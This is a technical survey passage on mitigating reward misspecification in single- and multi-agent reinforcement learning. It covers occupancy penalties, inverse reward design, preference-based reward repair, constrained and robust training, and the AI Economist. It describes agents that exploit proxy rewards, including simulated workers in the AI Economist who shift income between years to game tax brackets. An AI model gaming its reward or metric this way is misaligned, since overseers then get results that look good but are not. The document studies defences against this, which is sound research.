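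To apply the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. This is called occupancy regularisation, because a policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state and action. A second neural network estimates the divergence by learning to tell the two policies' visits apart. The table compares this with the more common penalty on differences in the actions chosen in each state. It shows the median true reward over five training runs for the best version of each penalty, and higher numbers are better:

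| Task | No penalty | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.4 | 16.9 | Same as actions | |

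Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. The penalty on visits closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 21% in the COVID-19 task. The penalty on actions barely helped with COVID-19 or insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but over time it moves a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

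These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. In the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin tasks, the proxy also had a wrong or missing term, so the results are only indirect evidence about wrong weights. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that some policies trained this way still visited states that the base policy never reached. The second network had too little training to recognise these states, and training it more reduced such visits.

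### When other agents change the states

All of these experiments had one learner. With several learners, the states an agent visits also depend on what the others have learned. If robot B starts blocking an aisle, robot A will take routes that the base policy seldom used and be penalized even though its own policy hasn't changed.

The designer can avoid this by measuring the divergence for the whole team. The theorem then applies to the joint policy, but the divergence grows quickly with team size. Suppose ten agents act independently in a one-step game, and each has a χ² of 0.25. The team's χ² is 1.25¹⁰ − 1, or about 8.3, so with r = 0.8 the amount subtracted rises from 0.3 for one agent to 1.7 for the team. Ten small changes together can therefore eliminate the room for improvement that one agent would have had.

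A penalty also does not remove conflicts of interest. If the base policy has both hurrying robots yield most of the time, each still gains 1 by hurrying more often. The penalty only limits how far they depart from the base policy.

The closest evidence with several learners comes from *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers learned rewards from comparisons of recorded episodes, then trained teams on those rewards with a penalty for joint actions that were rare in the recordings. In Overcooked, the teams scored 0 without the penalty, 150 with a moderate one and 240 with a heavy one. In a game where predators chase prey, the score rose from 4 to 30. The learned rewards were unreliable because the data was limited, not because the weights were wrong, and the penalty applied to unusual actions rather than unusual visits. Still,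 the results show that staying close to familiar behaviour can protect a team from a faulty reward.

### Treating the stated weights as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a designer's weights as a clue to the true ones. It assumes that the designer chose weights that worked well in the environment where they were tested. The learner then asks which true weights would have led to that choice:

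P(true weights | stated weights) ∝ P(stated weights | true weights, test environment) × P(true weights)

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot tested it on a floor where policies A and B were possible but the unsafe policy C was not. A safety weight of 0.2 produced B, but so would any weight below 2. If the designer would have been equally happy with any of these, the robot can infer from the stated 0.2 only that the true weight is below 2. If all values from 0 to 2 were equally likely beforehand, their average is 1. When the robot moves to a floor where C is possible, B has an expected value of 11 and C of 8, so the robot chooses B, whereas it would choose C if it treated 0.2 as the true weight.

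The method is formulated for one agent. With several agents, the inference must also account for how they affect each other. Suppose a designer chooses a delay weight of 2 because it makes both hurrying robots yield. Hurrying gains 3 points of speed and causes 4 points of delay across the pair, so yielding is better for the group whenever the true delay weight is above 0.75. The chosen weight of 2 is therefore consistent with any true weight in that range, and doesn't determine whether a robot alone on the floor should hurry.

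### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents preference-based reward repair, a method for correcting weights that fail in the environment they were written for, where inverse reward design is little help. The designer trains a policy on the proxy and records episodes from this policy and from a reference policy. A person then picks the better episode in each pair, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy. The designer repeats the process with the corrected reward.

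In the warehouse, suppose B is the reference policy and the proxy has produced C, with proxy scores of 7.8 for B and 9.6 for C. A standard model of preferences converts a difference d in return into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so the proxy predicts an 86% chance that the person will prefer C. If the person prefers B, the correction could raise B's score or lower C's. The method favours lowering C's, because reward hacking usually involves bad behaviour that scores too highly. It also discourages changes to episodes that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both tendencies are weakened over successive rounds, in case they are wrong for the task.

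In simulations of traffic, COVID-19 policy, insulin dosing and a small grid, the repaired rewards always produced better policies than the reference policy. The final results matched or beat those of every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. Even a random reference policy was enough. In the insulin task, however, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

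These experiments had one learner and three random seeds, and the preferences were generated from the true reward, not by people. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free comparisons of every possible pair of episodes from the two policies.

The method saves the most effort when only a few situations need correcting, but a wrong weight causes an error at every step where its term isn't zero. If the designer trusts the terms, it may be easier to estimate the weights directly from the comparisons. In the warehouse, two comparisons are enough, because preferring B to both A and C places the safety weight in the range where a full search picks B.

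### Preferences when several agents learn

With a single agent, recordings of the best policy can be enough to learn that policy from preferences. Zhang and colleagues prove that with several agents, recordings of an equilibrium are not enough to learn that equilibrium. The data must also show what happens when each agent deviates alone. If every recording shows two hunters catching a stag together, the data don't show what one of them would get by hunting a hare instead. That hunter would get 3 instead of 4, but if the payoff for hunting the hare were 5, hunting the stag together would not be an equilibrium. Covering these deviations takes far less data than covering every joint action. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions, but only 12 of them differ from a given one by a single agent's choice.

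They tested this with datasets of equal size. In Overcooked, teams trained on recordings of skilled pairs alone scored 3. Replacing a quarter of the recordings with random play raised the score to 35. When another quarter showed a skilled chef with a weaker partner, the score rose to 222. In the chase game, which needs precise movement, the amount of skilled play in the data mattered more than variety. These preferences were also simulated. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to data with corrupted entries, and its results likewise depend on how much of the game the data cover.

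Learning preferences accurately doesn't by itself remove a conflict of interest. If the comparisons for each robot reflect only its own speed and delay, both robots will still hurry. To correct this, the person making the comparisons has to judge the result for the whole group.

### Letting an outer process choose the weights

If the designer can score the final result, a search can find the reward weights. Urgun and Gungor's search used a language model to rewrite the rewards. Population-based training, another search method, trains many agents at once, each with its own reward weights, and periodically replaces the weakest agents with slightly altered copies of the strongest. DeepMind used it to train agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent had its own internal rewards for events in the game, and the search selected agents for winning.

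*Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) searches for incentives, such as road tolls, to add to the rewards of self-interested agents. The designer picks a set of tolls, trains simulated drivers until their behaviour settles, and scores the result. Bayesian optimisation then fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next tolls to try. On a simulated network of 13 roads based on part of London, the search placed tolls on three roads after 150 trials and substantially raised the drivers' total welfare. In another experiment, the method adjusted the rewards of 2,000 agents so that they spread across an area in a desired pattern.

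The method assumes that the designer knows the agents' own rewards, at least approximately, and that the agents are playing a potential game, so that they reliably settle into an equilibrium. Mguni and colleagues also argue that small changes in incentives change the equilibrium only slightly. The two hurrying robots are a counterexample, because both switch from hurrying to yielding when the delay weight passes 1.5. The total stays at −2 below that weight and at 0 above it, so a search that tried only nearby weights could find no improvement.

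An outer process also needs its own proxy, which can be badly chosen too. The planner in the London experiment scored tolls by how evenly they spread traffic over selected roads. If one of those roads could carry twice as much traffic as another, an even spread would not give the shortest journeys.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the outer process is itself a learning agent. It acts as a government that sets income tax rates for four or ten simulated workers, who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each worker's reward rises with its money after tax and falls with the labour it has done. The government collects taxes over ten simulated years and divides the revenue equally. Its reward is either an average of the workers' utilities, weighted towards those with low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity.

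Training the government and the workers at once is unstable, because each tax change alters what the workers should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the workers to highly random tax rates before the government began optimising them. In a simple one-step economy, the government learned roughly the tax rates that economic theory recommends. In the larger economy with four workers, its taxes scored 8% higher on the first measure of welfare and 12% higher on the second than a tax based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

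High-earning workers did learn to game the taxes by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80, but one who earns all 200 in a single year pays 50. If the two rates are swapped, the first worker pays 20 and the second pays 50. This explains why Zheng and colleagues didn't see the strategy under a simplified version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. The learned taxes didn't eliminate the gaming, but they raised welfare despite it.

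The results also depend on how the designer defines welfare. The Saez tax always beat the US tax on the first measure, but the US tax often did better on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the rankings hold only if workers don't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. The simulated workers can't, for example, hide their income or move abroad.

### Agents that learn their own shaping

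Some researchers have tried letting agents learn part of their own reward. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each of three agents a small network that learned an extra reward from the agent's own observations. The agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Their average reward was −24.2, which was not statistically significantly different from the −23.2 of independent agents without the extra networks. Agents that shared information during training scored 1.9.

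Akella concludes that learned shaping can't overcome the limits of decentralised training, which is a strong claim to base on one task and three random seeds. The networks also learned together with the policies, with no separate outer score to select rewards that improved the team's results. The highest-scoring agents covered 0.27 landmarks on average, compared with 0.89 and 0.96 for the other two groups. Akella attributes this to better positioning, but if the goal was to cover landmarks, these agents performed worst despite their high score. The experiment shows no benefit from this kind of shaping, but its reward is too doubtful a measure of performance to support a much broader conclusion.

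### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones the choice of weights. It returns a set of policies for the designer to choose from. No policy in the set can be improved on one term without getting worse on another. In the warehouse example, the set would contain policies A, B and C.

A simple way to build such a set is to train with many different weights, but this can miss some trade-offs. Suppose the robot could also learn policy D, with 8 deliveries and a safety score of 1.5. No other policy beats D on both terms, and if the designer needs at least 8 deliveries in every episode, D is the safest choice. With a weight of w on safety, D scores 8 + 1.5w. It beats B only if w is below 0.4, and C only if w is above 0.57, so no weight selects it. On a graph of deliveries against safety, D lies below the straight line from B to C, and maximizing a weighted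 sum can only find policies on the outer edge.

For a single agent, randomising can fill the gap. A robot that follows B two-thirds of the time and C one-third averages 8 deliveries and a safety score of 2, which is better than D. Such blends are always available to one agent because any point between two achievable points is also achievable, as the polytope described by Karwowski and colleagues shows. But the blend has a safety score of −2 in a third of episodes, so D is preferable if every episode has to be reasonably safe. Weights also don't reliably produce the blend. At w = 0.5 the robot is indifferent between B, C and every mixture of them, and at any other weight it prefers one of the two.

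### Limits instead of penalties

A designer can also replace a penalty with a constraint, such as an average safety score of at least 3. This removes the need for an exchange rate, although Laidlaw and colleagues object that it only shifts the difficulty to choosing the constraints. A common training method turns the constraint back into a penalty, and the algorithm raises the penalty's weight when the agents break the limit and lowers it when they are well within it. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied this method to cooperating agents.

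With one agent, there is a penalty weight at which the best penalised return equals the best return within the limit, a property known as strong duality. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that it can fail with several agents. In their example, two agents share a reward and may incur an average cost of at most 0.5:

| Joint action | Shared reward | Cost |
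|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One chooses 1, the other 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the agents randomise independently, they earn the most within the limit, 3.09, when each chooses 2 about 71% of the time. No penalty weight leads them to do this. Both choose 2 and break the limit if the weight is below 1, and both choose 1 and earn 3 if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two outcomes tie, so training could end with either. The agents could earn 3.5 within the limit if both chose 1 half the time and both chose 2 the other half, but they would need a shared coin flip to coordinate.

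Alatur and colleagues instead start from a joint policy that meets the constraint and let the agents improve it without breaking the constraint. In each round, only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy. This reaches an equilibrium within the constraint, but not necessarily the best one. If both agents start by choosing 1, neither gains by changing alone, so they stay at 3. The agents also have to coordinate their turns. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, remove that requirement and prove that, under some technical conditions, independent learners can reach an approximate equilibrium within the constraint.

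### Training for the worst plausible weights

A designer who can't choose a single weight may still be able to give a range, and then train the policy that does best under the worst weights in that range. Which policy does best depends on whether the designer compares the policies' values or their gains over a baseline policy. Suppose the safety weight lies between 0.2 and 1. B's lowest value is 7.8, at a weight of 0.2, and C's is 8, at a weight of 1. A designer comparing lowest values would choose C, although B would be worth 11 at a weight of 1. A designer comparing gains over policy A would choose B, because B gains at least 1 and C could lose 2.

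Liu and colleagues also measure returns relative to a base policy. They train against the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy under that policy. This gives a tighter guarantee than the earlier theorem. In the example with r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.125 to 0.14. But for a given r and χ², both guarantees become positive at the same proxy gain, so the tighter one doesn't make a weak proxy usable.

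A second version assumes that the reward's terms are known and only their weights are uncertain. It also reports the weights under which the trained policy performs worst, which shows the designer which terms the policy neglects. On the benchmark tasks, both versions had better worst-case returns than occupancy regularisation, as expected, since they were trained for that measure. Their true returns were competitive. When the evaluation included terms missing from the proxy, the second version lost some of its advantage, while the general version was barely affected. The second version is therefore better suited to correcting wrong weights than wrong terms.

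These tests had one learner. With several learners, caution about a weight can have side effects that depend on the number of agents. If the two hurrying robots know only that the delay weight is between 1 and 2, each could lose 1 by hurrying, so cautious robots both yield and the group gets its best total. A lone robot would yield for the same reason, even though hurrying would be worth 1 to the designer at the true weight.
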